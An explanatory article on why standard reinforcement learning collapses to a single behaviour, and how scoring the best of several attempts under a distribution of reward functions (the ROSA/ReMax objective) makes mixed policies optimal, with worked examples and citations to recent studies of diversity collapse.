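# Reward uncertainty as a source of diverse behaviour in reinforcement learning

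## Why standard reinforcement learning settles on one behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have long used it for game-playing programs and robot controllers, and AI companies now use it to fine-tune language models. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, and one fixed behaviour is always enough to reach the maximum. This is harmless in a chess program but less welcome in a model that writes stories or proposes molecules for testing, so researchers have tried many ways of keeping such models varied. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) proposes getting the variety from uncertainty about the reward. Its method replaces the single reward function with a probability distribution over several, and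 scores a handful of attempts together, for instance by the best of them.

### The one-step setting

The simplest version of the problem is the contextual bandit. In a situation x, the learner picks an action y, a reward function R scores how good that action is in that situation, and the episode ends. The learner's policy, π(y | x), gives the probability that it picks action y in situation x. A policy is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same situation, and stochastic otherwise.

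Fine-tuning a language model on single questions fits this setup fairly well. The prompt is the situation, the whole response is one action, and the model is the policy. The reward may come from a second model that imitates human ratings, or from an automatic checker that gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. Training with such a checker is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

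The standard objective is the expected reward. For one situation it is

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) · R(x, y), with the sum running over all actions y,

and for many situations it is the average of these sums. In words: multiply each action's reward by the probability of picking it, and add up.

Many tasks take more than one step. A robot's move changes the situation it faces next, so the value of an action includes the rewards it makes reachable later, and the objective becomes the expected sum of rewards over the whole episode. Text generation can take this form too. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, and the prompt plus the text so far as the situation. Because the reward arrives only at the end, and the current situation and chosen token fully determine the next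 situation, the whole response can also be treated as a single action.

### A fixed choice is always good enough

Suppose a policy can choose among three actions in one situation, A, B and C, with rewards 1, 1 and 0. If it chooses them with probabilities a, b and c, its expected reward is a · 1 + b · 1 + c · 0 = a + b = 1 − c. No policy can score above 1, because a weighted average never exceeds the largest number in it. The policy that always picks A scores exactly 1.

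The same reasoning covers any number of actions and any reward function. Putting all the probability on a best action in each situation does at least as well as any mixture, so a deterministic optimum always exists. For tasks with many steps, GX-Chen and colleagues cite Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook for the same conclusion, which holds as long as the situation includes everything relevant to what comes next.

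When actions A and B both have the highest reward, 1, infinitely many policies are optimal. Any split of probability between them gives the same expected reward, whether it is half and half, 99 to 1, or all on one action. If B's reward were 0.99 instead, choosing B with probability p would lower the expected reward by 0.01p, so the only optimal policy would be to pick A every time.

Under RLVR, many policies normally tie for the highest expected reward, because every correct answer earns the same 1 and a correct proof or program can usually take many forms. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the objective has the same value for every policy that only answers correctly. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that a policy that repeats one correct answer and a policy that spreads evenly over all of them are both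 at a maximum, so the gradient doesn't push training away from either. Which one training reaches depends on the path it happens to take.

### How training breaks the tie

Most of these systems learn by policy gradient. The oldest version, REINFORCE, works like this. The learner draws a response from its current policy and gets the reward. It then computes the direction in which to change its parameters so that this particular response becomes more probable, and takes a step in that direction, with a length proportional to the reward. On average the step is

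R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x), averaged over responses y drawn from the policy.

Probabilities add up to one, so whatever the step adds to one response comes out of the others.

GRPO, a reinforcement learning method commonly used for language models, draws a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each one an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, the correct ones get about +1.73 each and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all the responses are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the policy.

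This procedure reinforces an answer once for every copy in the sample, so it reinforces common answers more. Suppose A and B are both right and a group of eight contains five As and two Bs. Each copy has the same advantage, but A is reinforced five times and B only twice. The next group then tends to contain even more As. Lochab and colleagues trace this feedback loop to the point where the rarer answer stops appearing. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in fewer than 8% of groups of eight, and in the other groups it is not reinforced.

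Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, give an equation for the pull. They idealise: exact averages replace samples, and each action has one adjustable score that determines its probability. The logarithm of the ratio a/b then changes at the rate

a · (advantage of A) − b · (advantage of B),

where "advantage" now means an action's reward minus the policy's current average. In the three-action example both right answers have the advantage 1 − (a + b), which is c, so the rate is (a − b) · c. Whichever right answer is ahead gets further ahead. Starting from 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, the equation leads along this path:

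| Wrong answers (C) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (start) | 50% | 30% |
| 5% | 66% | 29% |
| 1% | 78% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 10% |

B was as good as A throughout, and it loses two thirds of its probability.

Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable and exponential, but for exact ties it is slower than exponential. The pull is proportional to c, so it weakens as the errors disappear. In this example, reaching 0.1% errors takes roughly ten times as long as reaching 1%, and a real training run would stop partway. The pull is zero when a and b are exactly equal.

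Sampling noise can make a policy settle on one correct output even when several start out equally likely. Lochab and colleagues ran GRPO on a toy problem with three correct outputs, starting from equal probabilities, and whichever came up more often in the early samples took over. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) likens this to genetic drift, the random loss of equally fit gene variants in a small population, and calculates that the fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) models GRPO's average update as neutral among correct answers, but the policy still drifts until only one or a few of them are left. There is some disagreement about whether the average update favours the most likely correct answer, but little about whether a long run ends with only one or a few.

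An experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows that training can neglect an outcome even when it earns as much reward as the alternative. On a small grid, two end points carried the same reward, but 35 paths led to the first and only 7 to the second. The policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training but then went to the first nearly every time, even with a bonus for randomness. To correct this, they divide each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome, so that the stable policy picks outcomes in proportion to their reward. On a benchmark where a model has to propose every causal graph that fits some data, this raised the share of valid graphs recovered from 16% to 44%.

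Dymetman describes another reason training favours a single response, which is that the model is limited in what it can learn. Developers often add a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from the original model. In theory, a very small penalty breaks the tie between policies that earn the same reward, and the best policy drops the wrong answers and keeps the original proportions among the right ones. But a language model writes token by token. To put all its probability on one correct response, it only has to learn a single next token at each position, while keeping the original proportions requires the right probabilities at every branching point.

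In Dymetman's example, a model generates sequences of three symbols from an alphabet of three, choosing each symbol based only on the previous one. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match, so nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the trained model put 97% of its probability on a single valid sequence. Other settings of the same model came much closer to the proportional ideal, but one of them produced valid sequences only 39% of the time, so it may not be useful. Dymetman presents the general claim as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

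### Measuring the loss

The name for all this is diversity collapse: the loss, during training, of distinct responses that are equally good or still useful. The usual yardsticks for a model that gets several tries are pass@k and best@k. The first is the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. The second is the highest score among k responses, usually averaged over many draws, and the two agree when the score is either 0 or 1. For a problem that the model gets right with probability p on each try,

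pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

To estimate pass@k, evaluators draw N responses, count the s correct ones, and calculate the share of all subsets of size k that contain at least one correct response. This share is 1 − (N − s choose k) / (N choose k). With 2 correct responses out of 10, pass@5 is about 78%.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. For example, a model might solve each of two problems on 10% of its tries before training, then solve the first on 90% of tries and never solve the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but its average pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 50%.

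In practice, the effect is milder. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mid-sized mathematics model, for 20 passes over a set of competition problems and tested it on two harder sets. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7% while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model began to solve some problems that the original model never solved in 256 tries, but it stopped solving a larger number, so a lower pass@256 does not prove that the model learned nothing new.

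pass@k also has a blind spot, and it is exactly the tie. The formula contains p and nothing else, so a model that always gives answer A and a model that alternates between A and B get the same mark. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, saw this in a small experiment on school arithmetic. They trained one model with GRPO and another by imitation of its own shortest correct solutions. The GRPO model's correct solutions were about 15% less varied in wording, yet pass@8 came out at 0.914 for one and 0.910 for the other.

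Counting distinct correct solutions avoids the problem. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of puzzles with many solutions, such as colouring a graph, where a program checks whether an answer is right and which solution it is. They measured the chance that two correct responses to the same puzzle are different solutions. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with three RLVR methods on five kinds of puzzle, and this chance fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and puzzle. In the starkest case, on Python puzzles, the number of problems the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22.

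All seven frontier models that the team tested on the same benchmark used fewer than 1.5 "effective" solutions per problem (a count that gives rare solutions little weight), even on puzzles with up to 355 solutions. But there is no before-and-after comparison for these models, so the figures don't show which part of their training is responsible.

The loss of diversity in language models during post-training may well not come from reinforcement learning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared the training stages of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. They drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the responses were in meaning. The finished reasoning model kept 38% of the original model's diversity, and the other finished model kept 34%. In the reasoning model, nearly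 all of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, here from just two teacher models. The reinforcement learning stage restored a little diversity. Versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the original model kept 93%.

That last number is weaker evidence against the theory above than it seems. On school arithmetic, the versions trained with reinforcement learning alone got 49 to 61% of problems right at the first try, against 56% for the original model. Since the training hardly changed accuracy, it had little chance to change anything else. Some of the lost variety was also among wrong answers, where losing it does no harm. When only correct answers are counted, 83% of the drop in variety remains on a test of instruction following, but only 38% on a coding test.

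The loss of diversity is also not universal. In *PRISM* (2026), reinforcement learning on an ordinary fine-tuned model raised pass@64 on mathematics and lowered it on code. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models are more varied than the data they should match, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct both too much and too little variety. Diversity collapse is a common result of fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tied rewards is one well-understood cause among several.

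### Who needs the variety

The clearest case is search, where a developer who can check answers easily may let a model try hundreds of times and keep the best result. The extra tries only help if they differ. d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 512 responses per problem from the frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol. On Python puzzles with several hundred solutions on average, those responses contained between one and four distinct solutions.

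Diverse behaviour is also useful in scientific discovery. Chemists want many good candidates to choose from, because a simulation score is only a rough guide to what will work in the laboratory. Sinha and colleagues therefore counted the distinct high-scoring molecules that a model found within 10,000 scoring runs. At the stricter of two score thresholds, their frequency correction found 1,580, compared with 418 for an established method.

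Variety also falls in creative writing, though the evidence is less clear. The finished Olmo 3 models wrote about 2.6 effectively distinct kinds of story per 16 attempts, compared with 6.9 for the original model. However, an AI judge preferred their stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports a similar drop in several model families, mostly worse in the larger models.

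Some of the better-known evidence that language models give similar responses is weaker than its reputation suggests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a 2025 study of this similarity. It confirmed that the models rely heavily on one idea when asked for a metaphor about time, with 15 models using a river in 80.5% of responses. However, it also found many less common images that the original study had missed, and it noted that the study had not compared the models with human writers. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested in the re-examination.

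Standard reinforcement learning can also settle on one answer when users disagree. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of cultural disagreements, such as individual choice against loyalty to the group. The models soon gave that side's answer by default. With more training they also became worse at giving the other side's answer on request, mostly because they could no longer match each answer to its side. This happens without a tie between answers, because each group of users has its own best answer and a single reward function can express only one ranking.

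## Why uncertainty about the reward matters only when several attempts are scored together

When users disagree, a model can be trained on several reward functions instead of one. This uncertainty about the reward matters only when the model gets several attempts and the best of them counts. If the model gets one attempt, the reward functions average into a single one, and a fixed behaviour is optimal, just as it is when training on one reward function.

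### Four ways to build a distribution over reward functions

A distribution over reward functions, written ρ, is a list of candidates R₁ to Rₘ with probabilities α₁ to αₘ that add up to one. Each probability can represent either how likely its candidate is to be right or the share of users whose wishes that candidate describes.

When a question has several correct answers, the designer can give each answer its own one-hot reward function, which assigns 1 to that answer and 0 to everything else, and treat these functions as equally likely. The uncertainty is somewhat artificial, since all the answers are known to be right. The model trains as if the user had one particular correct answer in mind and hadn't said which.

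Nobody can list every correct proof, so the designer needs a rule for sorting answers into kinds. GX-Chen and colleagues sorted solutions to mathematics problems by length. Each of their four reward functions returns 1 only for a correct answer within one length range. The shortest range is up to 400 characters, and the longest starts at 4,000. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, sorted pictures by colour, with one reward function for each of seven colour groups. The sorting rule also determines what kind of variety the model learns, and sorting by length gives it no incentive to find a second method of proof.

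Companies usually collect preferences by showing people two responses and asking which is better. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) use such votes to learn a small set of weighted reward functions that represents disagreement among users. They call the set pairwise calibrated if it reproduces the vote shares. For example, if 70% of annotators prefer one response to another, reward functions with 70% of the total weight should give that response the higher score. The method requires vote shares, so ideally several people judge each pair, but it doesn't require their identities or group memberships.

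Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for a single prompt, so no known method does it efficiently in general. But a small set of reward functions can come close. A number of functions proportional to 1/ε is enough for an average squared error of ε. Halpern and colleagues add reward models one at a time, training each on the error left by the earlier ones.

Vote shares do not determine the distribution. Suppose annotators split evenly on every pair among three responses, A, B and C. Half of them could rank the responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Or half could rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. Both possibilities fit the votes, but B is nobody's favourite in the first and C is nobody's favourite in the second, so a model that hedges between favourites would learn different things in the two cases. Halpern and colleagues accept that the true distribution cannot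 be recovered and look for any set that fits the votes.

Votes also show only which of two responses a voter prefers, not by how much. The size of the preference matters when a designer averages over reward functions. A function that runs from 0 to 10 counts ten times as much as one that runs from 0 to 1, so someone has to put them on a common scale.

Sometimes the designer can score the parts of a reward but can't say how much each part should count. A program passes some tests and fails others, or a route through a maze collects gold but misses the diamonds. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, draw the weights at random, with every combination that adds up to one equally likely. Each draw turns the component scores r₁, r₂ and so on into one candidate reward function, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

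Some reasonable compromises never score highest under any weighted sum. For example, three responses might have component scores (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The balanced response beats each of the others on one component, but with non-negative weights that sum to 1, it always scores 0.4, while one of the others scores at least 0.5.

The remaining case is a panel of imperfect reward models or judges. GX-Chen and colleagues paired each mathematics problem with eight judges, each of which gave a reward of 1 for its own target answer. Only some of the targets were correct, and the learner wasn't told which. The designer doesn't need to know either, but does need judges that make different mistakes and a rough estimate of how reliable each one is. If all eight make the same mistake, none of the candidate reward functions is correct, and hedging between them can't recover the correct one.

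### With one attempt, the uncertainty averages out

Take any of these distributions and let the policy draw a single action. For one situation, its expected reward is

Σₖ αₖ · Σ π(y) · Rₖ(y), with the inner sum running over all actions y.

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so this equals

Σ π(y) · R̄(y), where R̄(y) = Σₖ αₖ · Rₖ(y).

The average reward function R̄ is itself a reward function, so the argument for a single reward function also applies to it. A policy that always picks the action with the highest average reward does at least as well as any policy that mixes actions. This holds for every distribution over reward functions, however much they differ.

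If each of m correct answers has its own one-hot reward function, the average of these functions gives every correct answer a reward of 1/m and every other answer 0. This is the usual reward for correctness scaled by 1/m, so the correct answers are still tied.

Training on the average reward works worse when preferences are opposed. Suppose two users share a model. One rates response A at +1 and response B at −1, and the other rates them the opposite way. Both responses average 0, so every policy scores 0 and training favours neither response. When GX-Chen and colleagues gave a small language model two exactly opposed reward functions, ordinary policy gradient learned nothing. If 60% of users prefer A, the averages become +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. The best policy then always gives A, so the other 40% get the response they dislike every time.

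### Scoring the best of several attempts

The remedy in GX-Chen and colleagues' paper is to draw n actions independently from the policy, draw one reward function from ρ, and keep the highest reward that any of the n actions gets under it. Averaged over all the draws, this gives the objective

J(π) = E [ max( R(x, y₁), …, R(x, yₙ) ) ], with R drawn from ρ and y₁ to yₙ from π.

They call this family of objectives Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA). Its main member takes the maximum of the n scores, but the scores can be combined in other ways.

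The two opposed users show the difference. Let the policy pick A with probability p and B otherwise, and give it two attempts. The user who likes A is disappointed only if both attempts are B, which has probability (1 − p)², so this user's expected score is 1 − 2(1 − p)². The other user's is 1 − 2p². The average of the two is

2p(1 − p).

Always giving A or always giving B scores 0, while an even split scores 0.5. The even split is now the only optimal policy, whereas before it tied with the others. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of equally likely one-hot reward functions with different best actions, as long as n is at least two.

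The maximum over attempts has to come before the average over reward functions. Onoda and colleagues point out that if each picture's scores add up to one, summing them first gives every picture the same total, so the maximum is the same however many pictures there are.

They also tested the effect of the number of attempts scored together by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, on their seven colour rewards, each multiplied by a quality score. They then generated 12 pictures per prompt and averaged the best score for each colour. The original model got 0.236. Training that scored each picture alone gave 0.227, and training that scored sets of seven gave 0.370. Both runs used the same reward functions, so this is fairly direct evidence that having several of them helps only when attempts are scored together.

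### Best-of-n alone is not enough either

Even when several attempts are scored together, some deterministic policy is optimal if there is a single known reward function. If that function's highest value is 1, no set of attempts can score above 1, and a policy that repeats one best action n times always scores 1.

When the reward is either 1 or 0, the expected best-of-n score equals pass@n, and neither distinguishes between right answers. Training a model directly for pass@k, as several recent methods do, therefore doesn't break ties between them.

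Such training can still end with a more varied model, even though the optimum is unchanged. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying* that with two options worth 0 and 1, the score for n attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, flattens as the probability p of the better option rises. At p = 0.9, its slope is 1 for a single attempt and 0.004 for four. Training therefore slows down before the policy becomes deterministic, and a run that stops there keeps some variety.

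### Randomness in the draw and uncertainty about the reward

The ROSA objective contains two kinds of uncertainty, for which GX-Chen and colleagues use the standard terms aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the policy drawing its actions at random, which makes scores vary even when the reward function is known. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which reward function applies.

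Taking the maximum over randomly drawn attempts gives extra weight to good outcomes. With two attempts, the expected maximum puts three quarters of its weight on the better half of the policy's outcomes. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning uses summaries of this kind, usually with one reward function. ROSA computes the summary separately for each candidate reward function and then averages the results.

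Varying the attempts helps only because the same reward function scores all of them. If a different user, drawn at random from the two types, judged each attempt, A and B would each have an even chance of pleasing the judge. The best of two attempts would then score 0.75 on average under every policy, so always giving A would do as well as alternating. Repeating A is wasteful only when the same user judges both attempts, because a user who disliked the first A will dislike the second.

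The attempts must also be independent for the policy itself to need randomness. A model that could choose both responses together would give one A and one B, satisfy both users every time, and score 1. Two independent draws from an even split score only 0.5 because they are the same response half the time. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues have their model write several answers in sequence within one response, so each answer can depend on the earlier ones.

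### Two older ways of combining rewards

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is an older field that also uses several reward functions. Researchers in that field often combine the scores with some formula s, either before or after taking the expectation.

If the rewards are combined before averaging over actions, the objective is the expected combined score, E[s(R₁(y), …, Rₘ(y))]. However elaborate s is, it gives each action a single number, which is an ordinary reward, so there is again a deterministic optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues work through the one-hot case, where each action is the best one under a single reward function or under none. If s treats all the reward functions alike, it gives every best action the same value. The score is then the total probability of those actions, so spreading probability evenly over them scores no higher than always picking A.

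If the objective combines the rewards after taking their expectations, it has the form s(E[R₁(y)], …, E[Rₘ(y)]), which can favour a policy that spreads probability over several outputs. For example, suppose two one-hot reward functions each reward a different output, and s sums the square roots of the expected rewards. A policy that chooses the first output with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p then scores √p + √(1 − p), which is 1 for a deterministic policy and about 1.41 for an even split.

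During training, the learner has to estimate the expected rewards from samples. With one sampled action, one of the two rewards is 1 and the other is 0, so the estimated score is √1 + √0 = 1 whatever p is, and the estimate no longer favours the even split. Larger samples reduce this bias but don't remove it. There are workarounds, such as tracking the expected rewards in a separate estimate that updates at its own speed, but they make the algorithm more complicated. ROSA avoids the bias because it takes the maximum over actions drawn from the policy. Its objective is the average of those maxima, so sampling gives an unbiased gradient. ROSA can also sample a few reward functions at each step, while the multi-objective methods usually need the scores from all of them.

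The contrast is somewhat less sharp than GX-Chen and colleagues suggest. With one-hot rewards, the ROSA objective is Σₖ αₖ · (1 − (1 − pₖ)ⁿ), where pₖ is both the probability of the best action and the expected reward under Rₖ. So in this case ROSA is also a function of expected rewards, though it has the practical advantage of being chosen so that n draws can estimate it without bias. With graded rewards the two approaches differ more, because the expected best of n depends on the full distribution of scores, not only their averages.

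### Where the idea comes from

Search engine designers met this problem long ago. *Learning Diverse Rankings with Multi-Armed Bandits* (Radlinski, Kleinberg and Joachims, 2008) gives the standard example of the query "jaguar", which can mean the car or the animal. If most users mean the car, ranking each page by its own chance of being relevant fills the top of the list with car pages, even though a user who didn't want the first car page probably won't want the second.

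Radlinski and colleagues therefore describe each user by the set of pages the user would find relevant. They show k pages and count a success if the user clicks on any of them. This is a best-of-k score under an unknown reward function, averaged over a population of users. They credit Chen and Karger (2006) with an earlier ranking method that also accounted for how the relevance of one page depends on the others.

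Unlike ROSA, a search engine composes its list as a whole, so it can include one page about cars and one about animals without needing randomness in the final list. Finding the best k pages is NP-hard, even with full knowledge of what every user wants. But repeatedly adding the page that satisfies the most users not yet satisfied guarantees about 63% of the best possible result.

The version for policies goes back to a 2022 preprint by Sotetsu Koyamada, Paavo Parmas and colleagues, who wanted agents to explore without an exploration bonus. They proposed an objective called ReMax, which scores the best of several tries under uncertain values, and noticed that it makes the optimal policy random. In 2026, Nishimori and colleagues, including Parmas and Koyamada, published a fuller treatment with an algorithm for games and other multi-step tasks.

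Several groups proposed very similar objectives in 2026. GX-Chen and colleagues state that ROSA with the maximum is the same as ReMax in the one-step setting, and that the 2022 preprint had already reported the random optimum. Their contribution is to apply the objective to generative models, with an explicit distribution over reward functions and a wider choice of ways to combine the attempts. They also describe the Vector Policy Optimization objective as a special case of ROSA, while Onoda and colleagues, some of whom co-wrote the ReMax papers, describe it as a special case of ReMax. Both descriptions are right, since the two general objectives are the same formula for a single step.

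### When hedging is rational

Nishimori and colleagues stress that with only one attempt, the sensible choice is the action with the highest expected reward given current knowledge. Varying the attempts makes sense when there are several and someone can tell afterwards which was good. For example, a programmer can run tests on ten candidate programs, and a reader can pick one of four drafts. If the system instead returns one of the attempts at random, the expected reward is the same as for a single attempt, so there is no reason to vary them.

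Differences in taste among many users do not by themselves justify varying the responses. Say 60% of users want A, 40% want B, and each sees one response. Always giving A satisfies 60%. Giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time satisfies only 52%, because users often get the response that someone else wanted. Varying the responses is justified when each user sees several, as on a search page.

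A designer may well have other reasons to mix, such as fairness. Halpern and colleagues suggest training a separate model for each reward function and sometimes answering with one drawn at random according to its weight, so that minority views keep appearing in the output. However, this lowers average satisfaction in cases like this one.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues focus on cases where a machine later selects among the responses. They agree that optimising a known weighting directly is reasonable when the model gives a single answer. But many systems now generate a pool of candidates, keep the best and build on them. They argue that variety helps such a search even if the final weighting is known from the start, because responses that look worse early on may lead to better ones. This argument does not depend on uncertainty about the reward. With a known reward function and perfect training,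 repeating the single best response would still be optimal. They claim that real training commits too early and misses that response, and only experiments can show how often this happens.

Some uncertainty isn't worth acting on, even with several attempts and a reliable way to choose among them. Nishimori and colleagues compare a safe option that always gives a reward of 2 with a risky one that gives either a fixed reward or nothing, and averages 1. The policy gets two attempts, and the risky option's outcome is unknown but the same on both. If the risky option can give at most 2, the best policy ignores it because it can't beat the safe one. The best policy picks the risky option about 31% of the time when its possible reward is 10.

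A good compromise also reduces the need to vary responses. Suppose two equally common types of user each give 1 to their own favourite, 0 to the other type's favourite and 0.9 to a compromise. When the better of two tries counts, the best policy gives the compromise 80% of the time and each favourite 10% of the time. It scores 0.91, against 0.90 for always giving the compromise and 0.75 for an even split between the favourites.

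## What the optimal policy looks like and what it costs

GX-Chen and colleagues prove an exact formula for the optimal mixture when reward functions are one-hot, meaning that each rewards a single answer of its own. If the reward functions are equally likely, the best policy divides its probability evenly among their answers, and a single response earns as much on average as always giving one of those answers. If some are more likely than others, the best policy still mixes, but a single response earns less on average than the answer rewarded by the most likely function. How much less depends on n, the number of attempts scored together, as does whether the answers rewarded by the least likely functions get any probability.

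### Equally likely reward functions

Take m equally likely reward functions, and let pᵢ be the probability that the policy gives the answer that the i-th one rewards. As with pass@k, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts hits that answer is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The objective is the average of these chances:

J = (1/m) · Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

Probability spent on an answer that no reward function rewards is wasted, so at the optimum the pᵢ add up to one. Adding a little probability to answer i raises the score at the rate

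(n/m) · (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

With two or more attempts, this rate falls as pᵢ grows, so shifting some probability from a more likely answer to a less likely one raises the score. The only optimal policy therefore gives every answer the same probability, 1/m, whatever the number of attempts n ≥ 2. With one attempt, the rate is 1/m whatever pᵢ is, so all the answers tie, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

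With m reward functions and n attempts, the optimal policy scores 1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ. For four reward functions and eight attempts, that is 90%, against 25% for a policy that repeats one answer. Both policies have a single-draw reward (the expected reward from one response) of 25%, so in this case variety does not reduce it.

The designer chooses the weights, which needn't reflect how common each kind of answer is. Onoda and colleagues give equal weight to every kind of picture they want an image generator to cover. When they applied this to the perceived appearance of people in the pictures, a fairness score rose by 0.22 to 0.36 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and by 0.07 to 0.19 for FLUX.1-dev, depending on which of three automatic evaluators was used.

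### Unequal weights

If the reward functions have probabilities α₁ to αₘ, the objective becomes

J = Σ αᵢ · [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ],

and extra probability on answer i raises the score at the rate n · αᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. At the optimum, this rate has to be the same for all the answers that the policy uses. Call the common value λ. Solving for the chance that one attempt misses answer i gives

1 − pᵢ = (λ / nαᵢ)^(1/(n − 1)).

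The chance of a miss is therefore proportional to cᵢ = αᵢ^(−1/(n − 1)), which is larger for less likely reward functions. If the policy uses k answers, their probabilities add up to 1, so their chances of a miss add up to k − 1. This fixes the scale:

pᵢ = 1 − (k − 1) · cᵢ / (c₁ + … + cₖ).

With the reward functions ranked from most to least likely, k is the largest number that can be included while the last one still gets a positive probability. The rest get zero. Raising an answer's probability from zero increases the score at the rate nαᵢ, so the probability stays at zero if nαᵢ is no higher than λ.

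With two reward functions, the formula simplifies to

p₁ = α₁^(1/(n − 1)) / [α₁^(1/(n − 1)) + α₂^(1/(n − 1))].

Suppose 60% of users want answer A and 40% want answer B. With two attempts the exponent is 1, so the best policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. The users who want A miss out only if both attempts are B, so the best-of-two score is

0.6 · (1 − 0.4²) + 0.4 · (1 − 0.6²) = 0.76.

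When each user sees only one response, as in the earlier example, the mixture earns an expected reward of 0.52, while always giving A earns 0.60. With three attempts, the exponent is one half and the best policy gives A 55% of the time. The best policy approaches an even split as the number of attempts, n, grows.

With only two reward functions, the optimal policy always gives both some probability. If all the probability were on A, the marginal gain from A would be zero, while B would still have a positive marginal gain, however unlikely it is. With three reward functions, the policy can drop one. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C, and the policy gets two attempts. Each cᵢ is then 1/αᵢ, which gives 1.67, 3.33 and 10. Using all three answers would give C a probability of 1 − 2 · 10/15, which is negative, so the optimal policy drops C and gives A 67% and B 33%. At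 that point, adding probability to A or B would raise the score at a rate of 0.4, while adding it to C would raise the score at a rate of only 0.2.

With three attempts, the optimal policy narrowly excludes C, as the rates are 0.309 for A and B and 0.300 for C. With four, it chooses C with probability 11%. The table gives the optimal policies for different values of n and their scores when a user sees 1, 2, 4 or 16 responses.

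| Attempts in training | A, B, C | 1 seen | 2 seen | 4 seen | 16 seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.51, 0.38, 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 0.37, 0.34, 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.999 |

Each policy is the best in the column for the number of attempts it was trained with, but the loss from a mismatch between training and use varies. A user who sees four responses loses little if the policy was trained with two or sixteen attempts. A user who sees two responses would do better with a policy that always gives A than with the one trained with sixteen attempts.

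### Who gets served

For equal weights, GX-Chen and colleagues treat n as a setting that affects how well training works, since the optimum is the same for all n above one. With unequal weights, n also determines how often each group of users gets what it wants. When training and use both involve two attempts, the 10% of users who want C never get it. With four attempts they get it 37% of the time, and with sixteen nearly always. The majority, who want A, would always get it from a policy that gives only A, but they get it 89% of the time from the two-attempt policy and 94% from the four-attempt one.

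An opinion question shows how much this could matter. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) imagines a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. It suggests that a language model should ideally reflect this range of views. Treat each group as satisfied only by its own option, and the formula gives these policies:

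| Attempts | Minimum wage | Education | Basic income | Lower taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 26% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 | 47% | 26% | 19% | 7% |
| 16 | 30% | 25% | 24% | 21% |

With two attempts, the optimal policy exaggerates the majority view and never gives the least popular one. With sixteen, it gives all four views almost equally often. A developer therefore can't rely on this objective to make the model's answers match the survey.

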